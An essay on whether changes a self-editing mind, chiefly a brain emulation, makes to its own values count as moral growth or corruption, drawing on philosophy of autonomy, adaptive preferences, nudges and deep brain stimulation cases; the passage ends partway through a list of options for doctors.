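# Telling moral growth from corruption in a mind that edits itself

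## What is a self-editing mind, and why is growth hard to tell from corruption in one?

A self-editing mind can deliberately alter its own workings, including the parts that carry its values, meaning the things it cares about for their own sake. People already do this slowly and indirectly, through education, therapy, medication, religious practice and the choice of friends. A human brain running as software could do it far more directly, by changing the file. It might become wiser or kinder, but it might also damage the faculties it would need to notice that something had gone wrong.

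Value drift is change in a mind's values over time. It is moral growth when it makes the values better or improves the mind's grasp of what matters, and corruption when it makes the values worse or damages the mind's ability to judge them. The two are hard to tell apart in anyone, but harder in a mind that edits itself, because an edit can change the standards the mind would use to judge that edit.

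### Brain emulation and its current state

A brain emulation is a particular person's brain copied in enough detail to run as software with that person's memories, character and values. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Something similar should hold for values. The diary model can repeat what the diarist wrote about honesty, whereas an emulation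 would contain whatever in the diarist's brain made honesty matter, and someone could edit that.

To build one, neuroscientists would record the activity of a living brain. They would preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices under electron microscopes. They would then trace every neuron through the slices to recover the wiring. Finally, they would write a computer model that represents the neurons with equations, and adjust the numbers in those equations until the model's activity matched the recordings.

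Nobody is close to doing this for a human being. The largest whole-brain wiring map so far, of a male fruit fly, contains 166,700 neurons. Reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. By 2025, the largest piece anyone had mapped down to its synapses was a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of its neurons had been fully proofread.

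A wiring map also falls short of a working brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain steering a virtual body towards food, stopping to groom and then feeding. Within weeks a University of Washington team had trained a fly's body to walk using the wiring of a worm, which suggests that lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain model is faithful. Eon's head of engineering conceded to The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), lists learning, hormonal changes, internal states such as hunger, and plasticity (the rewiring of a brain through use) as largely missing. A brain would need these features to start caring about something new, so nothing now running can be used to test value change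 in an emulation.

Estimates of when that might change are rough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, gives three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, with error bars of 20 to 50 years. He also expects it to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage. The result would have a human kind of brain but no particular person's memories. Emulation of a specific person, the case that matters here, is further off still.

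Besides the technical assumptions, the puzzle about growth requires the philosophical assumption that an emulation would have values that could get better or worse. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) goes further, tentatively holding that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and could count as survival for the person emulated, much as waking from a coma does. Some philosophers reject this view, but the puzzle doesn't require all of it.

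### The hope that emulations keep human values

Much of the interest in emulation comes from people worried about artificial intelligence. In 2011 Anna Salamon gave a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, software with something like the full range of human mental ability. Salamon and Shulman both worked at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later released the recording (MIRI, 2014).

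Salamon began by arguing that the space of possible values is large. Values differ starkly even among animals, she said, and designing a powerful machine that would want to leave human arrangements standing is like threading a needle. Copying a person avoids having to design values, because the copy already has the person's. "They have our values," she said of emulations, and they care what happens to human beings, "maybe". Emulations would also be relatively well understood. In the abstract for the talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, Salamon pointed out that existing knowledge of human psychology could help people choose whom to emulate and design institutions for emulations in advance. Emulations could also provide more time for safety work. If a project four years ahead of its rivals ran its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have the equivalent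 of four thousand years to work on safety.

The Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) still presented emulation as a route to "human-aligned software intelligence".

But Salamon did not claim that the values would stay the same. She described emulation as an unstable state, and said that emulations might enhance their own thinking by altering their brains, "although once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". She also described a second way values could disappear, from an essay by Nick Bostrom. In a competitive economy, someone could engineer the skills needed for a job without the other traits that normally come with them in a person. Anyone who kept those traits would be at a disadvantage against competitors who had dropped them.

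So the case for trusting emulations covers a faithful copy that nobody has yet altered, but the ability to alter the copy is a main attraction of emulation. A mind can also become less human without becoming corrupt. Salamon showed a picture of soldiers marching when she said that human values have downsides too. If ordinary human values include some cruelty and much tribal loyalty, some departures from them would be improvements, and a rule that kept emulations human would forbid those too.

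### What software adds to changing oneself

Religious conversion or long therapy can change a person's values, sometimes deeply. An emulation could change its values in these ways and in several others.

A self-editing mind could test a change on copies of itself. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a mind that modifies thousands or even millions of copies, tests them over an extended period, and deletes those in which the change proved harmful or made no difference. This would provide evidence that a biological person can't get, since they can't meet a version of themselves who did not change. But somebody has to decide what the tests measure, and a test of productivity would pass a copy that had become quick but callous. Copies also diverge once they are running, as Shulman (2010) noted in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution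 of Superorganisms*, so one person might end up with many successors who disagreed about which of them had matured.

Speed matters because it removes the check that other people provide. Friends and family normally notice when someone is turning into a different sort of person, and say so. But an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through eighty subjective years in about twenty-nine days, so friends who went away for a month would miss a lifetime of change.

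Unlike neurosurgery, an edit to an emulation can be reversed, because the emulation could save a copy of itself beforehand and return to it later. Someone else could also use saved copies to keep its values from changing. But an edit is reversed only if someone wants to reverse it. Sotala gives the example of an emulation that cannot bear the stress of its friends dying and edits itself to believe that they are always alive. He calls this wireheading, which means altering oneself so that one's goals seem achieved when they are not. He remarks that such a mind "may no longer want to fix its broken state", in which case the edit has removed the only motive for loading the saved copy.

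Lastly, a self-editing mind could aim an edit at a single trait, whereas education and grief change many things about a person at once and give the person time to resist. Sotala discusses editing an emulation's brain state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue, leaving the rest as it was. It is an open question how cleanly anyone could do this. Salamon compared the brain's organisation to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that a change in one place has effects in many others, and Schons observes that nobody yet understands how neurons' firing relates to personality. Early edits would probably involve trial and error on copies, and the tests might miss some side effects.

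### The assessor who stopped feeling guilty

Suppose an emulation works as a claims assessor for an insurance company. She is good at the job but slow, because refusing claims bothers her. She rereads the file, wonders whether she has wronged someone, and sometimes reopens a case in her own time. Faster emulations are taking the work, so she turns down her capacity for guilt, expecting to change only her pace. She keeps her memories and can still recite every rule of fair dealing. A month later she is clearing three times as many files. When a colleague asks whether she has lost anything, she thinks about it and honestly concludes that she hasn't. She remembers the bad nights, but they now seem to her like a mild illness.

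Two accounts fit these facts, and her sincere report would be the same under either. In the first, her guilt was out of proportion to anything she had done, and she sees her work more clearly without it. In the second, guilt was how she found out that she had treated someone badly, and she can no longer find this out or notice that she has lost this ability.

Her earlier self is no better placed to judge the edit. She would have been appalled by a recording of the new assessor refusing a widow's claim and going off cheerfully to lunch, but partly because of the same capacity for guilt whose worth is in dispute. The edit made her worse by her old values and better by her new ones, and neither version of her is impartial.

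The assessor is a harder case than Sotala's emulation with the dead friends. Outsiders can check the emulation's false belief, but the assessor need not believe anything false. An outsider could count how many valid claims she now refuses, and a jump in that number would be evidence of corruption. Many claims are doubtful, however, and how much benefit of the doubt a stranger deserves is a question of value, the kind on which the old assessor and the new one differ. Brewer follows the question "How do I know if values change was good?" with "By whose lights?" in a short note on changes of this sort.

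### Result, process and identity

The confusion comes partly from treating three separate questions as one: whether the assessor's new values are better than her old ones, whether she acquired them in an acceptable way (philosophers call such a value change "legitimate"), and whether the mind now clearing the files is still the same person.

A change in values can have a good result but come from a bad process, or the reverse. If a hacker broke into an emulation and made it more generous without asking, its values might improve through a process that almost everyone would condemn. Someone who reads widely, argues in good faith and is gradually persuaded of a cruel doctrine has reached a bad result through a respectable process. Brewer makes this distinction from the point of view of a person about to choose, who can believe that changes in values usually turn out well and still doubt that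 "this particular process is one you should submit to". Consent helps to justify a process but does not settle whether it is acceptable. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard for digital minds when someone has engineered the consent, and a mind that can edit its own motives could engineer its own consent.

Identity matters for a different reason. If the edit produced a new person, the assessor has not grown or decayed but been replaced, and even an admirable replacement might be no comfort to her. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel asks how far a copy restored from an imperfect backup may differ from the original in personality, values and memories. He thinks small differences are surely acceptable, since people change in small and arbitrary ways from day to day, while huge ones would leave a being that merely resembles the original.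 He gives no threshold, and it is hard to see where one would come from. Identity also does not settle the other two questions, because someone can remain the same person and become worse.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone judging a proposed edit, including the mind that proposes it, can make two mistakes. They can block growth by rejecting an improvement that looks like damage from their current point of view, or they can let in corruption by accepting a change that a sounder mind would have refused. The EA Forum's entry on value drift describes both possibilities in ordinary human life: people may become wiser over time, and they may also recoil on learning that their future self has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. Their recoil does not show whether the change is growth or corruption.

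A mind that refuses every edit to its values can't be corrupted by an edit, but it can't grow through one either. To grow safely, it needs a test that separates good changes from bad ones, and philosophers have suggested several. The simplest is whether the changed mind endorses the change, meaning that it approves after careful thought. A stricter version requires endorsement beforehand as well. Under another test, changes are acceptable if they came about through perception and reasoning, but not if they were made by direct intervention, which means altering a mind through its physical or computational basis. A test of authenticity is whether the changed mind is still being true to itself. The most ambitious test is whether the change would be acceptable by the mind's idealised values, those it would have with better knowledge or fuller reflection.

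## Is it enough that the changed mind approves of the change?

The main reasons for letting a changed mind have the final word are that it has experienced both conditions and that it has to live with the result. The claims assessor who turned down her guilt has lived both with it and without it, while her earlier self could only imagine its absence.

Both reasons appear in writing about ordinary human choices. Paul and Sunstein (2025) observe in *As Judged by Themselves* that people may be uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off, so deferring to their judgement may promote their welfare as well as show them respect. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) formulates this idea as a principle, which she goes on to reject. The principle says that if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference for something later, and to be no worse placed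 to judge it then than she is now, she should prefer it now, because her future self is a kind of expert. Harman's example is staying in to work on a paper instead of going to a film, because tomorrow she will be glad she did.

Much depends on whether the later self is in at least as good a position to judge as the earlier one. This is disputed in the assessor's case, because she remembers the bad nights but may no longer understand why a file seemed worth lying awake over.

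### Approval that the change produced

Harman imagines a drug that warps a person's view of the world, so that she makes terrible choices, is happy with them and is glad she took it. Nobody who knew this beforehand would count her gladness as a reason to take the drug. That case is easy because her gladness is plainly unreasonable. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) describes a harder case, from a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown of the Fratellini family went on French television and blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The clown need not be confused about anything. He knows what his father did and is grateful for it, but what his father did helped make him the man who is grateful.

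Philosophers of medicine face the same difficulty with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to part of the brain. Witt (2017), in *Identity change and informed consent*, discusses a patient whose stimulation altered his personality and central projects, and made him approve of the changes. In Witt's view, "there is a relevant sense in which the approval is not his own", because the patient did not control it and the stimulation, rather than any independent deliberation, produced it. Witt concludes that the approval is heteronomous, meaning that it does not come from the patient's self-rule, and is to that extent unfit as informed consent. Doctors can't avoid the problem by relying on the consent the patient gave before treatment. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) notes that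 reported personality changes raise the question of which version of the patient consented.

### Kelly's brain and Larry's diet

Varelius (2020) gives the most careful reply to Witt in *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* He imagines Kelly, an art director who uses a future neuroscientific technique to become more creative, more able and more cheerful. It works. She had expected to remain "the same old Kelly" otherwise, but she now sees the world differently and wants to behave in ways she did not expect. She is pleased with all these changes, but her husband, Larry, suspects that she is pleased only because the procedure changed her. If he is right, the change is self-validating, meaning that it causes the changed mind to approve of it.

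Varelius takes his standard of autonomy from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. At a minimum, autonomous people rule themselves, free from control by others and from limitations that prevent a meaningful choice, such as inadequate understanding. He then looks for a way in which Kelly's approval falls short of this standard.

Kelly did not foresee how she would change, which may mean that her decision to have the procedure was not fully autonomous. But she knows now, so that ignorance can't undermine her present approval. Witt gives a more serious possible reason to doubt her approval, which is that the procedure acted directly on her brain without engaging her reasoning. Some techniques do engage a person's reasoning, such as neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a display of it. Varelius sets such techniques aside and supposes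 that Kelly's procedure was entirely direct.

Varelius's answer depends on Larry's past. A few years earlier, Larry had wanted the same improvements, so he gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, went to the gym and slept at least eight hours a night. After several months he was more creative, able and cheerful, and his personality had also changed in ways he had not expected. The effects of diet, exercise and sleep on his brain, rather than any reasoning, produced both these changes and his unreserved approval of his new self. Yet Varelius thinks that most people would call that approval autonomous. Larry knows his old self and his new one, he understands what changed him, and nobody else was in control.

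Varelius then checks whether some difference between the two makes Kelly's change more direct. Larry's change was slower, but slow changes can be harder to notice, and Larry noticed his only after it had happened. It took more effort, but working hard at the gym does not make the effect on the brain less direct. Larry could perhaps go back to his old habits, but Kelly's procedure might be reversible too, and reversibility has nothing to do with directness. The two changes are therefore equally direct, and if Larry's approval is autonomous, so is Kelly's. Someone could reply that neither approval is autonomous, since neither came from rational reflection, but Varelius thinks this leaves unexplained why autonomy should require such reflection. The comparison resembles Neil Levy's parity principle, which holds that altering a brain is no more suspect than altering a person's surroundings unless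 some further difference makes it so.

The conclusion is modest: self-validating enhancement *can* be autonomous. Varelius allows that coercion, manipulation or a mental disorder could make a particular case heteronomous.

This seems to answer Witt's argument as it stands. If approval is alien whenever something other than reasoning produced it, then much ordinary contentment is alien, including the kind that follows a good night's sleep. But Varelius judges each difference between the two cases by whether it makes Larry's change less direct, and a difference might matter for another reason. Kelly decided once, while Larry's reform took months, and every morning he had to decide again whether to go running, using whatever values he had by then. If Larry had begun to dislike the person he was becoming, he could have stopped partway, with much of his old outlook still in place. Varelius is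 right that gradual changes can escape notice, which makes this difference smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

### When approval has a setting of its own

Kelly's and Larry's approval came with their new traits, and nobody chose it separately, as might happen with an emulation. A person who eats more fish can't also adjust how he will feel about having eaten it.

An emulation could perhaps edit its own approval of a change. Suppose that a week after the edit to her guilt, the assessor feels uneasy about it. She could think it over or load her saved copy, but she could also edit out the unease. Or suppose that a company sells the guilt edit with approval included, so that fewer customers ask for refunds.

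Approval is evidence for a change only if the mind would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. In an invented example, the assessor starts by giving her edit a 50 per cent chance of being good, and minds like hers approve of 90 per cent of good changes and 30 per cent of bad ones. Her approval then raises the probability that the edit was good to 75 per cent. But if the bundled version makes customers approve of 95 per cent of both good and bad edits, her approval leaves the probability at 50 per cent, however sincere she is and however long she thinks about it.

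Larry's approval is not worthless in this way, because he might not have approved. Plenty of people take up jogging and come to dislike the sort of person it makes them. The comparison between Larry and Kelly may therefore extend to an emulation that edits a trait and leaves its approval alone, but not to one that edits both.

Varelius considers whether Kelly's approval might draw only on capacities that the procedure left untouched. He suspects that after such an extensive change there might be none, and that it would be difficult to tell in any case. The emulation could do better in this respect, because it could compare its file before and after the edit and see which parts differ. If the parts that do the judging were the same in both, its approval would count for more. This assumes that somebody knows which parts those are, and that a change elsewhere does not alter how they work. Salamon's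 comparison of the brain to spaghetti code is a reason to doubt both assumptions.

A self-editing mind could learn how an edit would change it by trying the edit on copies first. It would then be in roughly the position of Mike, whom Varelius briefly mentions. Mike is like Kelly, except that he knew beforehand every way in which his personality would change. But as Varelius says, the procedure might still have caused Mike's approval, so foresight doesn't solve the problem of self-validation.

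Disclosing the edit does not remove the problem either. Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it explains someone's commitment only so long as it stays hidden from them. His example is a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. Members of the audience think they want ice cream because it is nice. If someone tells them about the adverts, they have to find other reasons for wanting it or disown the desire. An emulation's edits need not be hidden, since the assessor could read in a log that somebody had raised her approval. On Colburn's account, she could then look for other reasons to approve, but the edit would already have inclined her to find them.

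Approval is an attitude about one's other attitudes, but it has a history like any other attitude, and that history counts against it if the change itself produced the approval. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave such approval a special standing in their well-known view that people are autonomous when their higher-order attitudes endorse their ordinary desires. Colburn discusses a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to be obedient to her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes that she had no such disobedient desires. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and tried to revise the wish, because her upbringing may have implanted it.

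### Autonomous and still corrupt

Even if Varelius is right about Kelly, and nobody has altered her approval separately, it does not follow that she has grown morally. The example makes her more creative, able and cheerful, so a reader is unlikely to worry that she has become a worse person. But if she also stopped minding hurting people, Larry included, and liked this about herself, she would still know exactly how she had changed, nobody would control her, and the comparison with Larry's diet would work as well as before. Her approval would therefore still be autonomous, even though she had become corrupt.

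Varelius himself says that his argument does not show that self-validating enhancement is morally unproblematic. Autonomy, on the account he uses, is about who runs a person's life, and people can run their own lives badly. If the assessor chose her edit freely and stands by it, that may be a good reason for other people not to restore her guilt against her will, but it gives the widow whose claim she refused no reason to think the refusal was fair.

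### Wants that shrink to fit

Emulations would also come to approve of their circumstances, perhaps by editing out whatever made them object. Sotala's suggestion of removing the neural effects of boredom and fatigue would appeal to an emulation with no prospect of a day off. Afterwards it might truthfully say that it doesn't want one, and its employer could cite its contentment as proof that the hours are reasonable.

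In *Sour Grapes*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1983) described the human version of this problem. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they have adjusted to what is possible. He was criticizing the utilitarian practice of judging social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes is no loss to him, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by citing his preferences.

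Elster objected to the fox's change of mind but not to character planning, in which people recognise the limits on their options and deliberately shape their wants to suit. Colburn says the difference is that the fox's change is covert. It works only if the fox doesn't see what causes it, whereas character planners know what they are doing and may even become more autonomous by doing it.

By this standard, an emulation that knowingly deletes its wish for time off is a character planner, which seems too generous. Colburn notes David Zimmerman's worry that Elster's view can't distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone whose options have been drastically cut consciously gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Self-editing would make self-abnegation quick and easy. Knowingly deleting a desire also does no more than self-deception to justify the restriction that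 frustrated it.

However, it is sometimes sensible to want less. An emulation that stops longing for its old body, which it can never have back, may have lost only a source of misery. The employee's case is different because somebody could change its hours, and its wish for a day off was a reason to change them.

### Glad either way

Governments face a version of the problem when they use nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. A cafeteria might list the healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves", and people make that judgement after the nudge. Sunstein later worked with the philosopher L. A. Paul on an objection to this test that concerns transformative experiences, Paul's term for experiences that change a person's values.

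Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, sets out the objection using someone who prefers not to have children. Suppose the government nudges him into adopting a child. He forms a strong bond with the child, his preferences reverse, and he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though the government steered him towards something he did not want and he approves only because the steering worked. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, had already acknowledged that some nudges produce the preferences by which people later judge them.

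Another problem, as Paul and Sunstein point out, is that people in such cases might be happy whichever way they chose, so the test does not pick out one answer. In Harman's example, a fourteen-year-old is considering having a child. If she has one now, she will love him and be glad she did. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child, love that one, and be glad she waited. If future gladness were a sufficient reason, she ought both to have a child now and to wait.

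Harman thinks the principle of deferring to one's future self rests on a deeper mistake. The young mother's later gladness would be reasonable. She may even agree that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still not wish her son away. Her love for him makes that preference reasonable, but at fourteen, before he exists, she has no such love, so she would be unreasonable to share it. The case is a problem for anyone who relies on later approval, because no drug or edit has tampered with the mother's approval. Likewise, the assessor may have made friends in her new free evenings whom she would never otherwise have met. If she can't wish the edit undone without wishing them away, her gladness may be reasonable and still be little evidence of whether she was right to turn down her guilt.

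Howard would let later approval count, provided that the person deciding considers the attitudes that every relevant option would produce. The clown's father considered only the future in which he broke his son's legs. He should also have considered the future in which he left them unbroken, and the son would presumably have been glad of that. An emulation could run an edited copy and an unedited copy for a year, then ask each whether it was glad to be as it was. If the edited copy was glad and the unedited one had come to envy it, that would be some evidence for the edit. But each might well be glad to be itself. Paul and Sunstein suggest that some measure of welfare could break such ties, though they have serious doubts about whether the lives can be compared on a single scale. Pettigrew instead proposes weighing the values of a person's earlier and later selves together.

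### Regret is suspect too

Regret is weak evidence too, even though a mind that regrets its edit is at least not flattering itself. An edit can produce regret as easily as approval, whether or not the edit was good. Varelius describes self-invalidating enhancement, in which a person rejects his new self *because* the procedure changed him, and holds that the same reasoning about autonomy applies to it.

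The assessor might instead have turned her guilt up, hoping to treat claimants more fairly, and succeeded. She would then be more prone to feel guilty about everything, including the edit. She might reproach herself for altering her own mind without asking her family, and wish she had left it alone. Her regret would come from the trait she had improved. A change that lowered an emulation's mood could have a similar effect, since a gloomy mind may regret most of what it has done.

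Only a mind that regrets an edit will want to restore its saved copy. So if many emulations edited themselves and were free to go back, the edits that survived would tend to be those that caused approval, whether or not they were improvements. Some kinds of growth would be especially likely to be undone. For example, an emulation that made itself more sensitive to other people's pain might find the first month unbearable, restore the earlier copy, and feel relieved.

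## What if the mind approves both before and after the change?

An edit can't cause approval that came before it, so an obvious repair to the test of later approval is to require the mind's approval before the edit too. Pettigrew considers this repair for nudges, where a nudge would be legitimate only if the person, thinking clearly and knowing the facts, would be happy with it both before and after. That rules out the nudge towards adoption, which the man would have rejected beforehand.

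Asking twice can turn out in four ways:

| Before the edit | After the edit | What the answers support |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | The best evidence of the four that the change is good, though both answers may rest on the same mistake |
| Approves | Disapproves | Either the mind misjudged what the change would be like, or the change altered the standards it judges by |
| Disapproves | Approves | Either the mind grew in a way it could not appreciate in advance, or the change was self-validating |
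| Disapproves | Disapproves | Strong evidence against the change, unless the mind had bad values and finds better ones painful |

A mind that approves of a change beforehand and disapproves afterward hasn't always made a mistake. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would improve her taste and raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had.

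Disapproval both before and after the change is not decisive either. If someone forcibly made a cruel emulation compassionate, it might object beforehand because it enjoys being cruel, and afterwards because it can't bear to remember what it did.

Approval both before and after the change is better evidence than approval at only one of those times. In the earlier example, one approval raised the probability that the claims assessor's edit was good from 50 to 75 per cent. A second, independent approval would raise it to 90 per cent, but an approval installed as part of the edit would add nothing.

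But the two approvals are unlikely to be independent. When the assessor approved beforehand, she was tired of lying awake and afraid of losing her work to faster emulations. In the same job, she is now rewarded for being content.

A mind that edits itself voluntarily has nearly always approved beforehand, or it would not have made the edit. So it matters how much of the change the earlier approval covered. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail would help him do so. If he loosens up about as much as he wanted and is glad of it, he has approved of the same change twice. The assessor approved beforehand of working faster, but she now also approves of not minding about the widow, which she had never considered.

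### Approving twice of a bad bargain

A change can be a poor choice even when both approvals cover all of it. Pettigrew imagines a man who rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will come to rate the two lives at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, so adopting passes the repaired test. If he stayed childless, he would slightly regret it, because he would still prefer parenthood. Yet adopting would exchange a life he would rate at 120 for one he would rate at 12. Pettigrew concludes that he should stay childless and accept the regret.

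The test fails because each approval only compares life with the change to life without it at a single time, so it misses a fall in the value of both. For example, an emulation could refine its ear for music. Beforehand, it slightly prefers having the finer ear. Afterwards, it hears faults in every performance and gets little pleasure from any of them, but it would still rather hear the faults than miss them.

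### The nobleman who bound his later self

When the two answers differ, someone has to decide which one counts. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a well-known case in which a young Russian nobleman sides with his earlier self. He will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should no longer think of him as the man she made the promise to.

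Suppose he does ask, in middle age, calmly and with reasons. His wife may feel that agreeing would betray the young man, and that only the young man could release her from the promise. But the middle-aged man is the one who has to live without the land.

Many people will side with the young nobleman, but perhaps only because they like his politics. Another young aristocrat might fear that he will become a socialist, and make his wife promise never to let him give the estate away. He has the same claim to authority as the nobleman, since he too speaks before the change and regards his present values as essential. Yet few people would want his wife to keep that promise if he wanted to give the estate away at fifty.

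*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) describes a case of this kind of reversal. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to send a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, partly because people may reasonably give more weight to the selves with whom they share more memories and values, and Fernando shares more with his present self than with his retired self.

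Burri then introduces Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should lock in the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for her to favour her later values, because they are morally better. If so, the earlier view has no authority just because it came first.

The nobleman might have a better argument. If he expects his ideals to fade because owning land is pleasant, rather than because he will learn something about land reform, he has a reason to distrust his later view because of its cause rather than its timing. His wife could make the same argument against the young aristocrat's view if he clung to his estate only because he had never met a peasant.

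Binding a later self is easier to justify when the change is brief. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for half an hour, and that at half past one he will wish he had stopped after five minutes. He can install an app that logs him off. The app frustrates him briefly, but his earlier and later selves both approve of it. The nobleman, however, may never return to his old opinion, so his document could frustrate him for the rest of his life.

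Pettigrew also points out that many philosophers think people lose autonomy when someone removes options they would have chosen. Whether binding a future self reduces autonomy depends on who is supposed to be autonomous. If it is each successive self, the nobleman takes away some of his older self's autonomy, but if it is the whole person, he may just be directing his own life. Pettigrew leaves this question open, but he objects to a theory of rational choice that would hold people to whatever plan they once thought best, because they could then never form new preferences and act on them.

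An emulation could do what the nobleman did by locking the part of its file that stores its values and giving a friend the key. The friend would be in the position of the nobleman's wife, except that the emulation might ask for the key the next morning, after a subjective year of thought.

### The patient who chose the psychiatric ward

Doctors have had to decide whether to follow the wishes a patient expressed in one mental state or in another. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a brain structure that helps control movement. The electrical stimulation let him move but also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser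 did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his motor symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden.

As Leentjens (2017) later explained, the margin between too little stimulation and too much had shrunk as the disease progressed. Eventually no setting let the man both think clearly and function physically. He could live in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself. When the stimulation was off, his doctors judged him competent to decide. In that state he chose the ward, and he entered it under a legal committal he had asked for.

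Like the nobleman, the patient decided for a later self whose opinion would not count. But the nobleman was trying to keep his later self from acting on changed values, while the patient knowingly put a self with impaired judgement in charge of his life. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes a passage in which Walter Glannon calls this paradoxical, because an autonomous decision would deprive the man of his autonomy, including his capacity to decide later whether to continue the treatment.

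The doctors deferred to the unstimulated man because in that state he could understand his situation and weigh the alternatives. He had already been manic by then, so they were not deferring to him because he spoke first. His ability to understand and weigh the options seems a better basis for authority than which state came first, and it explains why his choice deserved respect even though it led to a condition in which his choices would not deserve it.

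But he accepted the mania in order to be able to move, so his choice is not evidence that the mania was good for him. It is also unclear how much being bedridden influenced him, since he had to decide while suffering the symptoms he wanted to escape. Philosophers disagree about whether he was protecting his autonomy or choosing the state in which he felt more like himself. Richter objects that such readings are speculative without the patient's own account.

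Testing the assessor's competence would not help, because she could pass the test with her guilt turned up or down. Under English law, a person has capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Richter describes a similar limit on advance instructions. They can help when a patient falls into an untreatable mania and can no longer decide. But if the device has only changed his personality, Richter thinks it would be too intrusive to remove it against his will, even if he had asked for its removal before the treatment.

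### Asking in both states

In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) propose a procedure for patients who remain competent whether their deep brain stimulation device is on or off. Because most of the psychological effects of stimulation wear off within hours, doctors could ask these patients about an important treatment twice, once in each state.

They illustrate this with an invented patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that will make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She understands both operations equally well whether the device is on or off.

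If the answers agree, Meier and D'Sa see no need to inquire further. If they differ, as Ruth's do, doctors could respond in five ways:

- **Follow the answer from the patient's usual state.** This is the state in which she has done most of her living and thinking. But her treatment may change, and then it will no longer be the usual one.
- **Follow the latest answer.** She has had the most time and information by then, although she may have spent only a short while in the state in which she gives it.
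- **Follow the earliest answer.** She has had the least time to think, and current law does not let an earlier decision bind a competent patient, so this would require a new legal mechanism.
- **Confront each state with the other's reasons.** Doctors would record her explanation word for word, switch the device, ask again, and only then show her what she said before.
- **Change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states.** Agreement would be welcome, but suitable treatments may not exist, and doctors could reach agreement by leaving her almost nothing to choose between.

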